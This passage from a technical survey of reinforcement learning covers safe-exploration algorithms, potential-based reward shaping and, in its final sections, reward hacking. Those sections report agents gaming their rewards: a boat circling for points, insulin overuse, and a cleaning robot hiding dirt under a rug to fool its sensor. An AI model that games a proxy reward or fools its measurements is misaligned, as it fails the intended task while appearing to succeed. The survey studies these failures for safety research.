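where a larger β means more caution. Suppose the limit is 4 and β is 2. A state with a predicted hazard of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1 has an upper bound of 4.5, so the robot stays out. If measurements nearby reduce the standard deviation to 0.5, the bound falls to 3.5 and the robot can enter. It can then take measurements there and extend the map further.

A later algorithm, GoOSE, directs this expansion towards a goal. Like SafeMDP, it doesn't account for the robot slipping into a state it didn't intend to enter. Shinde and colleagues developed S.S. Explorer to handle such slips. In its basic form, the robot enters a state only if the hazard there is below the limit, it can get back to the starting region through safe states, and random slips on the way won't take it somewhere unsafe.

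Shinde and colleagues compared S.S. Explorer with a baseline adapted from GoOSE. In two tests, a simulated ground robot had to cross terrain with hidden hazards. On the grid, the robot moved in the intended direction with a probability of only 0.35 and otherwise slid diagonally. In the third test, a simulated arm had to push past containers of unknown weight without tipping any beyond about 18 degrees. The table lists the baseline first, then S.S. Explorer.

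| Task | Runs per method | Runs with a violation | Runs that reached the goal safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground robot on a grid | 80 | 65% / 0% | 35% / 100% |
| Ground robot in continuous space | 425 | 49.8% / 6.8% | 41.8% / 70.4% |
| Arm among containers, smaller assumed disturbance | 55 | 50.9% / 3.6% | 36.4% / 81.8% |
| Arm among containers, larger assumed disturbance | 55 | 50.9% / 0% | 36.4% / 76.4% |

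These figures are unusually informative because they count individual violations. However, no violations in 80 runs is still compatible with a true violation rate of nearly 4%. The baseline was not designed to handle random slips, so the large gaps mostly show how much worse a method does when it ignores them.

S.S. Explorer used a good deal of prior knowledge. It started in a safe region with a nearly exact figure for the size of the random slips and, like SafeMDP, relied on nearby states having similar hazard levels. Shinde and colleagues attribute its violations in continuous space mainly to poor settings for the Gaussian process. When they let the robot lower β whenever it got stuck, it reached the goal safely in 88% of runs instead of 70%, but violations rose to 9.9%.

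### SOOPER

S.S. Explorer must be given a model of how the robot's actions move it, including how much it slips, before it starts exploring. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm that learns this model from experience but requires the designer to supply a cautious fallback policy, which can come from a simulator or recorded data. SOOPER works on a constrained Markov decision process and is designed to keep the expected cost within the budget in every episode of training.

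The algorithm first trains several neural networks on all the data collected so far. Each predicts what happens after an action, and the spread of their predictions gives an uncertainty σ(s,a). SOOPER then looks for a policy that does well in this learned model:

maximise E[Σₜ γᵗ (r̃(sₜ,aₜ) + λ σ(sₜ,aₜ))]

Here r̃ is the task reward with a modification described below. The bonus λσ makes planning optimistic, which encourages the learner to gather data that help with the task and data that let it establish that more policies are safe. The learner can try dangerous actions in the model without harming anything.

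On the real machine, SOOPER keeps a running account of cost. Before each action it calculates

cost so far + γᵗ Q_c(s,a)

where Q_c is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking action a and then following the fallback policy. It is pessimistic because it adds a penalty in proportion to the model's uncertainty. If the total is below the budget, the machine takes the action. Otherwise, the fallback policy chooses instead.

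Suppose a car has a cost budget of 5 and γ is 0.9. At step 2 it has used 2, and Q_c for the proposed action is 3. The total is 2 + 0.81 × 3 = 4.43, which is within the budget, so the car takes the action. It brushes a tyre at a cost of 1, which is discounted to 0.81 and raises the amount used to 2.81. At step 3, Q_c for the next proposed action is 3.5, and the total is 2.81 + 0.729 × 3.5 = 5.36. This exceeds the budget, so the car switches to the fallback policy while it can still expect to finish within the budget.

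The planner has to learn to avoid these switches when something better is possible. In the learned model, a run therefore ends wherever the account would trigger the fallback policy, and the planner receives a pessimistic estimate of the fallback's return from that point. If the fallback would return 4 and a safe route that never triggers it would return 9, the planner gets a higher return by finding that route. When Wendl and colleagues removed these early endings, costs remained high on a cart-and-pole task and a simulated race car.

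The safety theorem has four assumptions:

1. Random disturbances follow a Gaussian distribution with a fixed variance and are independent from one step to the next.
2. The next state, the reward and the cost change gradually with the state and action, and the designer knows the maximum rates.
3. The dynamics, meaning the way actions change the state, belong to a class of functions of limited complexity, and the designer knows the limit. This allows the learner to generalise from a limited amount of data.
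4. The fallback policy stays within the budget in every model that is plausible before learning begins.

The theorem also requires a calibrated model, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, the true dynamics lie within the model's error bars for every state and action in every episode. Under these conditions, SOOPER keeps the expected cost within the budget throughout training with probability 1 − δ. An unlucky run can still exceed the budget, because the guarantee covers only the expected cost.

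A second theorem limits the reward lost during learning. Over N episodes, the regret compared with the best policy within the budget grows no faster than

Γ^(7/2) × √N

where Γ measures how much the data could reveal about the dynamics. The average regret per episode goes to zero if Γ grows more slowly than about N^(1/7). Earlier algorithms of this type often explored without regard to reward before starting on the task, so their guarantees covered only the final policy.

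### SOOPER in simulation and on a race car

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, including PointGoal and humanoid walking. They trained each fallback policy in a version of the task with altered physics, such as weaker motors or a longer pole, and then let SOOPER learn in the correct version. They ran each experiment with five random seeds.

SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout training on all five tasks, and on each task it matched or beat every competing method that stayed within the limit. The three competitors were two ordinary solvers for constrained problems and SAILR, an earlier safe-exploration algorithm that also uses a backup policy. But the researchers measured cost as an average over 128 runs, so the results don't show how many individual runs exceeded the limit.

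They then trained a real remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. The car made 60 decisions per second, and its controls and position measurements were delayed. Its fallback policy came from a simulator. After training, the car earned roughly twice as much reward as the fallback policy, and its average cost stayed within the limit in every round of training, again over five seeds. In a second experiment, they used a fallback policy trained on 25,000 recorded steps, about ten minutes of driving. The car again improved on the fallback policy while staying within the limit.

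The cost of hitting a tyre was the car's kinetic energy at that moment, so a slow bump had a much lower cost than a crash, and the car could make some contact and stay within the limit.

### When the assumptions fail

The Gaussian noise assumption seems the least critical. Wendl and colleagues added uniformly distributed noise to the actions, up to an eighth of the full action range, and SOOPER still met the cost limits on all five tasks. That noise was bounded and independent from step to step. The test doesn't cover rare, violent disturbances, such as a gust of wind that overturns a drone.

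The second assumption is already false in the experiments. The race car's cost jumps from zero to its full kinetic energy as soon as it enters the area around a tyre, so the cost doesn't change gradually. The car still stayed within its limit, but the theorem can't explain why. A sudden change in the dynamics, such as a motor starting to resonate at a certain speed, would probably be more serious.

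If the designer underestimates how complex the dynamics are, the model's error bars will be too narrow and the account will underestimate future cost. Overestimating the complexity is safer, but the larger uncertainty penalty makes the car switch to the fallback policy too often.

The proof can require a very large penalty. For γ = 0.99, four state variables, a noise standard deviation of 0.1, error bars of two standard deviations and a maximum cost of 1 per step, the theorem's formula gives a penalty of about 5,900 times the uncertainty. An uncertainty of 0.001 would then add about 6 to the estimated cost of a single step. When Wendl and colleagues tried different penalties on the cart-and-pole task, larger ones kept costs within the limit more consistently but reduced performance.

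If the fallback policy exceeds the budget, switching to it cannot restore safety. Wendl and colleagues tried three fallback policies with different degrees of caution, and SOOPER safely reached near-optimal performance with each. But they had trained all three to be cautious enough for the change in physics, so this experiment doesn't show how SOOPER performs with an unsafe fallback.

Calibration is the hardest condition to check. The proof requires error bars that are correct everywhere, but in practice SOOPER estimates them from disagreement among neural networks. Networks trained on the same data can all make the same wrong prediction, for example about a patch of oil the car has never crossed. The running account would then let the car drive onto the oil at full speed.

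### Checking several possible worlds

Vignola and colleagues account for uncertainty about the dynamics with an algorithm that draws a set of possible models and accepts a policy only if it stays within a slightly reduced budget in all of them. If one of the models is close enough to reality, the policy is also safe on the real machine.

The number of models needed to guarantee this can be very large. It is at least

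M = ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−n(B²/2 + φ)))

where n is the number of state variables, B limits how far reality can differ from the initial model, and φ grows as the required match becomes closer. With n = 4, B = 1, φ = 1 and a 5% risk of failure, about 1,200 models are enough. If φ is 3, the number rises to 3.6 million. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer were enough in practice, but the smaller number no longer has the guarantee.

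Their algorithm also explores differently from SOOPER. It maximises reward but requires each policy to pass through states with at least a minimum amount of uncertainty. If the most rewarding safe policy already does, the learner doesn't explore further. Exploration stops when no safe policy meets the requirement.

In simulated pendulum and cart-and-pole tasks, the algorithm stayed within its cost limit in every episode across five seeds. A version that checked only the average model broke the limit on both tasks, which is evidence that ignoring uncertainty causes harm. On a real race car, the full algorithm also stayed safe, while the average-only version had higher costs. Vignola and colleagues ran that experiment with three seeds and reported costs rather than crashes, so the results cannot be compared directly with the figures for S.S. Explorer.

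### Practising in a learned world

A learner can avoid all harm during training by practising only inside a learned model. This requires recordings that show harm, but no fallback policy or rule about hazards. *SafeDojo* uses a video model that predicts what a robot arm's camera would show after a sequence of movements. One neural network classifies the predicted images as showing success or not, and another estimates the probability of a collision. The arm's policy learns from these estimates, using a Lagrange multiplier to limit the predicted risk of collision.

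The developers trained the video model and the collision detector on 1,500 simulated attempts for each group of tasks, half of which included collisions. These simulated collisions did no real damage, but they were needed because a learned model cannot reliably predict a hazard without examples of it in its training data.

| Simulated test | Completed tasks | Completed without a collision |
|---|---|---|
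| Obstacles near the target, SafeVLA | 54.25% | 45.00% |
| Obstacles near the target, SafeDojo | 64.50% | 53.25% |
| Obstacles along the path, SafeVLA | 56.50% | 49.50% |
| Obstacles along the path, SafeDojo | 57.00% | 49.62% |

SafeVLA, SafeDojo's strongest competitor on collision-free success, learned by direct trial in the simulator. With obstacles near the target, SafeDojo completed more tasks without a collision because it completed more tasks overall. About 17% of each method's completed tasks involved a collision. This advantage almost disappeared when the obstacles were along the path, an arrangement neither method had trained on.

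In a modest number of trials on a real robot, SafeDojo completed 76% of its tasks, and 70% without a collision. *SafeDojo* acknowledges that meeting the limit on predicted cost during training does not show that the deployed robot meets the original limit. Errors in the video model can also accumulate over long sequences of movements.

People can supply some of the missing knowledge about harm. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) had people drive a car inside a learned simulator, where they could leave the road or hit other cars. The participants then compared pairs of short clips and gave reasons for their choices. If someone preferred a clip because the other was unsafe, that choice could count more heavily when the system learned its reward.

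Training this way puts no real car in danger. But Kazantzidis and colleagues point out that violations can still occur in deployment if the learned reward doesn't capture the safety requirements.

### What a safe policy leaves to learn

A safe policy can be almost useless, so already having one, as SOOPER requires, does not necessarily solve the hard part of the problem. For example, a policy that keeps a car parked avoids collisions but never reaches the destination. The fallback policy on the real race car did drive, but SOOPER earned roughly twice as much reward.

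A fallback policy that can do something useful also speeds up learning. In one PointGoal experiment, Wendl and colleagues made the goal harder to find by halving its radius. They compared a learner whose fallback policy had learned to reach the larger goal with one whose fallback only braked. Both learners started from the same trained policy and stayed within the cost limit, but the one with the braking fallback improved more slowly. Learners that started from scratch failed to master the task within 200 episodes.

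The critic's point is stronger when there is no easy way to stay safe. A helicopter cannot stop in mid-flight, so a fallback policy has to work from whatever position exploration has put the helicopter in. Designing that policy may require an accurate simulator or recordings of safe flights, and gathering those recordings could be dangerous too.

A safe starting policy can also limit what the learner finds. Vignola and colleagues guarantee near-optimal performance only among policies the learner can reach from a safe starting policy through gradual, safe changes. Suppose a car can safely stop before a gap or jump it at full speed, but any speed in between lands it in the gap. A learner that starts by stopping and gradually increases its speed has no safe way to discover the jump.

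## When an added reward leaves the task unchanged

Reward shaping adds extra rewards to a task to make it easier to learn. If R is the reward of the original task and F the added reward, the learner trains on

R′ = R + F

and the designer then uses the resulting policy on the original task. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that in classical shaping the original objective remains the standard by which the designer judges the policy.

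Shaping is therefore different from changing the task. Suppose the owner of a coffee robot subtracts 0.05 from its reward for every second of a delivery because she wants her coffee hot. The deduction is part of the task, and she would accept a few more spills for a faster delivery. If she instead adds 0.05 for every step towards the table, only because the robot learns too slowly, she doesn't want the trained robot to behave differently. She needs to know whether the best policy for R + F is also the best policy for R.

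### A bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a learner to balance on a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (Randløv, 1998) describes the simulation in Danish. At each step the learner received measurements of the bicycle's lean and of the handlebars, and chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to shift its weight. For the balancing task, the only reward was a penalty for falling. The learner fell about 500 times on average before it could stay up for 1,000 seconds.

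Riding to a goal was harder because the learner had to steer and balance at the same time. In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The learner rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, according to a passage from their paper quoted in Klassen's (2016) slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. On each lap it earned reward while heading towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

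A short corridor shows the same failure in numbers. A robot stands at the closed end of the corridor, four steps from a goal that pays 1 and ends the run. The discount factor γ is 0.9. The designer adds a bonus of 1 for each step towards the goal. If the robot walks straight there, its return is

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.729 × 1 = 4.17

where the last term is the goal's own reward. If it shuttles forever, one step forward and one step back, it collects the bonus on every other step:

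1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81) = 5.26

The robot can do better still by walking three steps and then shuttling just in front of the goal, which returns 6.16.

A smaller bonus would work here, since walking to the goal is the best policy with any bonus below about 0.27. But if γ is 0.99, the bonus has to be below about 0.02, because the robot gives more weight to later trips. To choose a harmless bonus this way, the designer has to know the length of the loops, the discount factor and the value of the goal.

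### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of added reward that is harmless without such calculations. The designer gives each state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

whenever the learner moves from s to s′. Since a step to a better state earns reward and a step back costs reward, a loop yields no profit.

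Suppose the potential in the corridor is minus the distance to the goal. The first step forward earns 0.9 × (−3) + 4 = 1.3, and the next three earn 1.2, 1.1 and 1. A step back from distance 3 to distance 4 earns 0.9 × (−4) + 3 = −0.6. Each round trip between these two positions is worth 1.3 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.76, and repeating it forever is worth 0.76 / 0.19 = 4.00.

| Behaviour | Task reward alone | Bonus of 1 per step forward | Potential of minus the distance |
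|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the goal | 0.73 | 4.17 | 4.73 |
| Shuttle from the start forever | 0 | 5.26 | 4.00 |

Potential-based shaping adds exactly 4 to both returns, so walking to the goal keeps its lead of 0.73.

The proof adds up the shaping rewards over a run of T steps:

Σ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of every state between the first and the last appears twice in this sum. It is added when the learner reaches the state and subtracted on the next step, with the same discount, so the two terms cancel and the sum telescopes. If the run ends in a state with potential zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The same is true if the run never ends and the potentials stay within fixed limits, because γᵀ shrinks to zero.

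The learner cannot change its starting state, so shaping shifts the expected return of every policy by the same amount:

V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)

When an added reward leaves the task unchanged, the same policies are optimal with and without it. Klassen points out that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal, because a policy that falls 0.1 short of the optimum under the shaped reward also falls 0.1 short on the original task.

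Ng and colleagues also proved that the potential-based form is necessary unless the designer makes further assumptions about the task. For any other added reward, there is some task in which it leads the learner to a worse policy. The same reward can be harmless in other tasks. For example, a bonus of 0.2 per step forward is not potential-based, but walking to the goal remains the best policy in the corridor when γ is 0.9.

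To see why, write F(s,end) for the bonus on a step from s straight to the end of the run. If F is potential-based and the end has potential zero, Φ(s) must equal −F(s,end). Substituting this into the formula gives

F(s,s′) + γF(s′,end) = F(s,end)

so a detour through s′ has to pay the same as the direct route. If the bonus is not potential-based, this equation fails for at least one pair of states. Suppose the detour pays 0.5 and the direct route 0.2. In a task whose own rewards make the direct route better by 0.1, the learner will take the detour.

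A designer who knows how the environment works can change the reward in more ways without changing the optimal policies. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all such changes for a given task. The theorem of Ng and colleagues is valuable because it doesn't require knowledge of the environment.

### Endings and time limits

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that shaping subtracts each potential on the transition after it is added. A terminal state has no next transition, so its potential must be zero for the cancellation to hold.

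Suppose there is a hole beside the start of the corridor, and falling in ends the run without reward. A careless designer gives every state a potential of 5, including the hole and the goal. This potential provides no guidance, but it adds 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 to the reward for every step. Falling into the hole takes one step and returns −0.5. Walking to the goal takes four steps and returns −0.99, even with the goal's reward, so the best policy is now to fall into the hole.

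Setting the potential to zero at the hole and the goal restores the correct ranking, with walking to the goal returning −4.27 and falling into the hole returning −5.

Some researchers deliberately drop the requirement that terminal potentials be zero. When only the goal gives a reward, this requirement means that every run ending elsewhere has the same return, however close the learner came to the goal. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) therefore leaves non-zero potentials at the ends of runs, which has a stronger effect on learning speed but may change the optimal policy.

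Time limits cause a related error. Suppose the potential is 4 minus the distance to the goal, so it is 0 at the start and 3 one step from the goal, and the system stops every run after ten steps. A robot that waits one step from the goal until the run ends gets a return of 0.9¹⁰ × 3 = 1.05, while a robot that enters the goal gets only 0.73. With a limit of 100 steps, the return from waiting would be less than 0.0001.

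If the time limit is only a convenience of training, the learner can correct for it by bootstrapping, adding its estimate of what would have followed the last state. Under shaping, a correct estimate is V(s_T) − Φ(s_T), which cancels the leftover potential:

γᵀΦ(s_T) + γᵀ[V(s_T) − Φ(s_T)] = γᵀV(s_T)

If the time limit is part of the task, the designer can set the potential to zero at the last step, which makes the potential depend on time as well as state. Devlin and Kudenko extended the guarantee to such potentials in 2012, according to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025).

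Even when the potential changes over time, the added reward must subtract the same potential when the learner leaves a state as it added when the learner arrived. Bahrpeyma observes that value estimates, human feedback and predictive models all change while a modern system trains, and potentials built from them change too. Suppose the learner stores a step that added 0.9 × 2 for reaching some state. If the designer then updates the potential so that the step out of that state subtracts 3 instead of 2, the two amounts no longer cancel.

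### Shaped rewards on a changed machine

The theorem holds for any transition probabilities, so a potential remains harmless when the machine or its surroundings change. However, the system must compute the added reward from the state the machine actually reaches, which may not happen with a learned reward.

An expert's demonstrations are equally consistent with a reward R and with R plus potential-based shaping, because both have the same optimal policies. A reward learned from demonstrations can therefore contain shaping that nobody intended. If the learned reward depends only on the current state and action, any such shaping is based on the next states that followed in the original environment, even if the transitions later change.

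Suppose the corridor robot has two buttons, and the left one moves it towards the goal. With the distance potential, the learned reward for pressing left at the start is 1.3. A repair then swaps the buttons' wires. Pressing left now pushes the robot against the end wall, but the learned reward is still 1.3 each time, which gives a discounted return of 13 over an endless run. Walking to the goal with the right button returns −0.56, even if the learned reward still adds 1 on arrival. If the system recomputes γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) from the robot's real position, pushing against the wall returns 4.00 and walking to the goal returns 4.73, as before.

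### Shaping as a starting guess

Potential-based shaping changes how a learner gets to the optimal policy. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) compares two learners that use Q-learning with a table of estimates. One receives shaping rewards. The other receives none but starts with the potential Φ(s) added to all its Q values in each state s. He shows that if both have the same experiences, they make the same corrections to their Q values throughout learning.

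Suppose the shaped learner in the corridor starts with all estimates at zero, and the other learner starts with −4 at distance 4 and −3 at distance 3. Both take one step forward. The shaped learner's target is 1.3 + 0.9 × 0 = 1.3, so its error is 1.3. The other learner's target is 0.9 × (−3) = −2.7, so its error is −2.7 − (−4) = 1.3. With a learning rate of 0.5, the estimates become 0.65 and −3.35, which still differ by 4. Wiewiora proves by induction that the two learners' estimates keep their initial differences after every step.

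The two learners also choose actions with the same probabilities if their choices depend only on the differences between Q values in a state. Greedy and ε-greedy selection work this way, as does softmax selection, which picks better actions more often without excluding the others. Wiewiora concludes that a designer who stores Q values in a table should fill in better starting values instead of shaping the reward. Shaping may still help with a neural network, which has no table to fill in.

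The best starting guess for Φ is the optimal value function V*. With Φ = V*, the optimal value under the shaped reward is zero in every state, so very little is left to learn. Ng and colleagues approximated V* in a grid where each step gave a reward of −1 and a move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8. Klassen explains that each attempt to move towards the goal gets the agent about 0.8 steps closer on average, so a state at distance d has a value of roughly −d/0.8.

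Bad starting estimates can keep a learner from finding the optimal policy, because potential-based shaping also rewards some useless actions. If the corridor robot pushes against the end wall, it stays at distance 4 and receives a shaping reward of 0.9 × (−4) + 4 = 0.4. Suppose a purely greedy learner starts with all estimates at zero and tries this first. Its estimate for pushing against the wall rises to 0.2 while the others remain at zero, so it repeats that action forever. Walking to the goal is still the optimal policy, but the learner never tries it.

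In Wiewiora's terms, this learner started with an estimate of −4 for a state worth 0.73. He warns that starting values below the true ones can make the time to find a goal grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In deterministic environments, starting values above the true ones avoid this. The designer can raise the potential to 5 minus the distance everywhere except at the goal, which changes the shaping reward for pushing against the wall to −0.1. But the final step into the goal then earns −4 from shaping and only 1 from the task, so the robot receives a total reward of −3 when it first reaches the goal.

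### The lava experiment

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured how much such differences matter. They trained agents on two navigation tasks in 9 × 9 grids. In one, a wall with a single opening separated the start from the goal. In the other, the barrier was a line of lava, and stepping into it ended the run without reward. The map changed after every run. Agents had 324 steps to reach the goal, saw only a square of 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 cells around themselves, and had no memory.

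Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained all agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. They changed only the added reward and registered their main comparisons before the runs. They ran each of the 16 combinations of task, view and reward 10 times, for 3 million steps per run.

They compared two potentials, both zero at the goal and in the lava. The first was minus the straight-line distance to the goal, and the second was minus the length of the shortest path around obstacles. Another group of agents earned a bonus whenever the straight-line distance fell and received no penalty when it rose. The table shows results in the lava task, with the larger view first. The learning score runs from 0 to 1 and is roughly the average success rate over all of training.

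| Added reward | Learning score | Final success | Early runs that ended in lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 / 0.44 | 76% / 71% | 22.5% / 18.7% |
| Straight-line potential | 0.45 / 0.45 | 61% / 71% | 53.3% / 58.2% |
| Shortest-path potential | 0.84 / 0.79 | 93% / 89% | 28.9% / 43.0% |
| One-way bonus (larger view only) | 0.00 | 0% | 7.7% |

The shortest-path potential sped up learning with both views, although with the larger view the improvement over no shaping was barely statistically significant (p = 0.0499). Agents without shaping failed mainly because they didn't find the opening, and the shortest path leads through it. The straight-line potential had no detectable benefit, since it often directs agents toward the barrier.

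None of the 20 agents with the one-way bonus learned either task. They went back and forth like the corridor robot. Shuttling between two neighbouring cells takes six actions, including the turns, and is worth about 2.0 in discounted reward, while reaching the goal gives at most 1. These agents rarely died in the lava task, so a low death rate alone does not show that an agent has learned the task.

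During the first 500,000 steps, the straight-line potential more than doubled the share of runs that ended in lava, compared with no shaping. Khabibullaev and Dandekar had predicted an increase, based on the rule that terminal potentials are zero. All other potentials were negative, so stepping into lava raised the potential to zero and earned a positive shaping reward. Halfway to the goal, a step into lava earned about 0.5, while the best step forward earned about 0.12.

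Over a whole run, the discounted shaping rewards added up to the same total whether the agent died or reached the goal, so entering the lava was never optimal. The agents had to learn that from experience, and many runs ended in lava in the meantime. Comparing death rates was not one of the registered tests, but the difference is large and appears with both views.

A designer cannot solve the problem by giving the lava a low potential, because that would break the terminal condition. Khabibullaev and Dandekar instead tried lowering the potential of cells next to the lava. This made no detectable difference to learning, and 56.3% of early runs still ended in lava. The only way through is an opening in the same row as the lava, so this kind of penalty can also discourage the agent from using it. On a real machine, protection during training would have to come from something else, such as a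 cost budget or a shield.

Shaping could also slow learning in the task without lava. With the smaller view, agents without shaping had a learning score of 0.94, compared with 0.82 for the straight-line potential. Three of the ten agents with the shortest-path potential never learned and looped until the time limit. In those runs, timing out earned more undiscounted reward than reaching the goal, much as the robot earns 0.4 for pushing against a wall. But when Khabibullaev and Dandekar raised the potential so that idling was penalized, two of ten agents still failed, and the cause remains unknown.

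The study covers two small grids and one algorithm with fixed settings. The training software also rescaled the rewards, so the theory applies only approximately. The advantage of shortest-path distance over straight-line distance has some support elsewhere. Khabibullaev and Dandekar describe a drone experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which the success rate at the highest speed was 0% with straight-line distance and 43.75% with shortest-path distance, though that reward was not potential-based. They also cite Adamczyk and colleagues, who used a learner's own value estimates as the potential. This helped in some environments and made learning worse in others.

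### Novelty bonuses

The novelty bonuses that encourage exploration are also added rewards, and most are not potential-based. A bonus based on visit counts kept throughout training fades, so its effect on the objective may be temporary. Many newer bonuses reset every episode, so their effect may persist.

*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) examines two exploration bonuses, E3B and NovelD. E3B rewards observations that differ from those earlier in the same run. NovelD rewards a step to a more novel observation, but only on the first visit to that observation in a run, and does not penalize a step to a less novel one. Neither bonus is potential-based, so either may change the optimal policy.

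Restricting the bonus to first visits stops the robot from shuttling, but it can still reward a detour. Suppose a side passage of ten cells opens at the start of the corridor, and the robot earns 0.2 for each cell it enters for the first time in a run. Walking straight to the goal gives a return of 1.42, while touring the side passage first gives 1.47. Because the bonus resets every run, even a fully trained robot always starts with the tour.

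Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, repair such bonuses by letting the potential depend on anything that has happened in the run. To see how this can work, let bᵢ be the bonus at step i and define

Φₜ = Σ γ^(i−t) bᵢ, summed over all steps i before t

This potential is the total of past bonuses, scaled up to offset later discounting. It makes γΦₜ₊₁ − Φₜ equal to bₜ, so the learner receives its usual bonus at every step until the last. When the run ends, the potential drops to zero, which subtracts the accumulated bonuses and makes their discounted total zero for every policy. Walking straight to the goal again returns 0.73, and the tour followed by the goal returns 0.09.

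Forbes and colleagues point out that an agent that has converged to an optimal policy cannot use the converted bonus for reward hacking, which means gaining reward in ways that fail the task. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) generalises the conversion and proves that the general form covers every kind of potential-based shaping.

The deduction that cancels the bonuses can be very large. After the tour, the robot loses 15.4 on the step into the goal, where the task's own reward is 1. To predict this deduction, the robot has to remember its bonuses as well as know its current position. The method also works only if every run ends, because a robot that could wander forever would keep its bonuses. The designer therefore has to apply the deduction at the time limit as well.

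Gradually reducing the bonus to zero during training leaves only the original reward by the end, so the bonus doesn't have to be subtracted later. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* describes such a method by Behboudian and colleagues, who had found in 2022 that an earlier way of converting bonuses into potentials could change the optimal policy. With this method, the learner still needs enough time after the bonus is gone to unlearn the detours it encouraged.

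## When the designed reward misstates the task

The shaping theorem guarantees that adding a potential-based reward leaves the optimal policies of the original task unchanged. If the original reward is wrong, shaping does not correct it. In most practical tasks the designer has to write the original reward too, so potential-based shaping solves only part of the problem.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists some of what matters on a drive: progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the car, passenger comfort, and effects on everyone outside the car. A reward has to combine all of these into one number. Passengers, manufacturers, regulators and pedestrians would each weigh them differently, and nobody knows the right weights.

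Suppose a designer gives a car 1 point per kilometre and subtracts P points for a crash, which ends the trip. On a 10 km trip, arriving earns 10 points and staying parked earns 0. If P is 3, crashing halfway earns 2, which is more than staying parked. If P is 50, crashing halfway earns −45, which 4.5 completed trips offset. In general, driving earns more than parking if the car averages more than P kilometres per crash, so the designer would have to set P to a million to require a million kilometres per crash. A designer who picks 50 because it looks large next to 1 has set a very low safety standard, probably without noticing.

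### Bad shaping, omissions and fooled sensors

A proxy reward is the reward the learner optimises, as distinct from what the designer wants. Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward in ways that fail or damage the intended task. It can result from a badly shaped reward, a proxy that omits something the designer wants, or a corrupted measurement.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case of bad shaping, a learner trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players earn points for hitting targets along the course and none for progress. The learner found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, the learner scored 20% more than human players on average. DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward that changed the optimal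 policy because it wasn't potential-based. A potential-based reward would have subtracted the points as the boat left each target, so circling would have earned no net reward.

One could also classify the boat race as an omission. The points were the game's own score, and OpenAI had assumed a high score would mean finishing the race. The points count as shaping only if we treat finishing the race as the original task.

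Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, give a clearer example of an omission. They trained policies to dose insulin for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The proxy measured the risk of a dangerous drop in blood sugar, while the true reward was based on the expected cost of treatment, including hospital visits and insulin. They priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 extra units. Larger neural networks lowered the risk but used so much insulin that the treatment cost more overall. Whether this is a failure depends on the patient, since someone with good insurance might prefer the lower risk.

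When the measurement is corrupted, the designer has chosen the right goal, but the learner can make the sensor give a false reading. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) simulates a robot that can either carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug. The sensor counts a covered cell as clean. In a room with four dirty cells, a robot trained on the sensor's signal scored 23 out of a possible 24 in its final test run but delivered no dirt to the bin.

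### Hackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is safe to optimise. Let J₁(π) be a policy's expected return under one reward and J₂(π) its expected return under another. The two rewards are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Two reward functions are unhackable if no switch from one policy to another raises the return under one reward and lowers it under the other.

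Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair of rewards is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms but earns less true reward. If the proxy rewards 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable as long as the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. Any improvement on the proxy then adds at least one clean room, while neglecting the kitchen loses at most one, so the true reward cannot fall.

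The proxy is no longer safe when the robot can clean rooms with any probability. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else, while another cleans the attic 40% of the time and always cleans the kitchen. The first policy scores 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. The second scores 0.4 on the proxy and 1.4 on the true reward.

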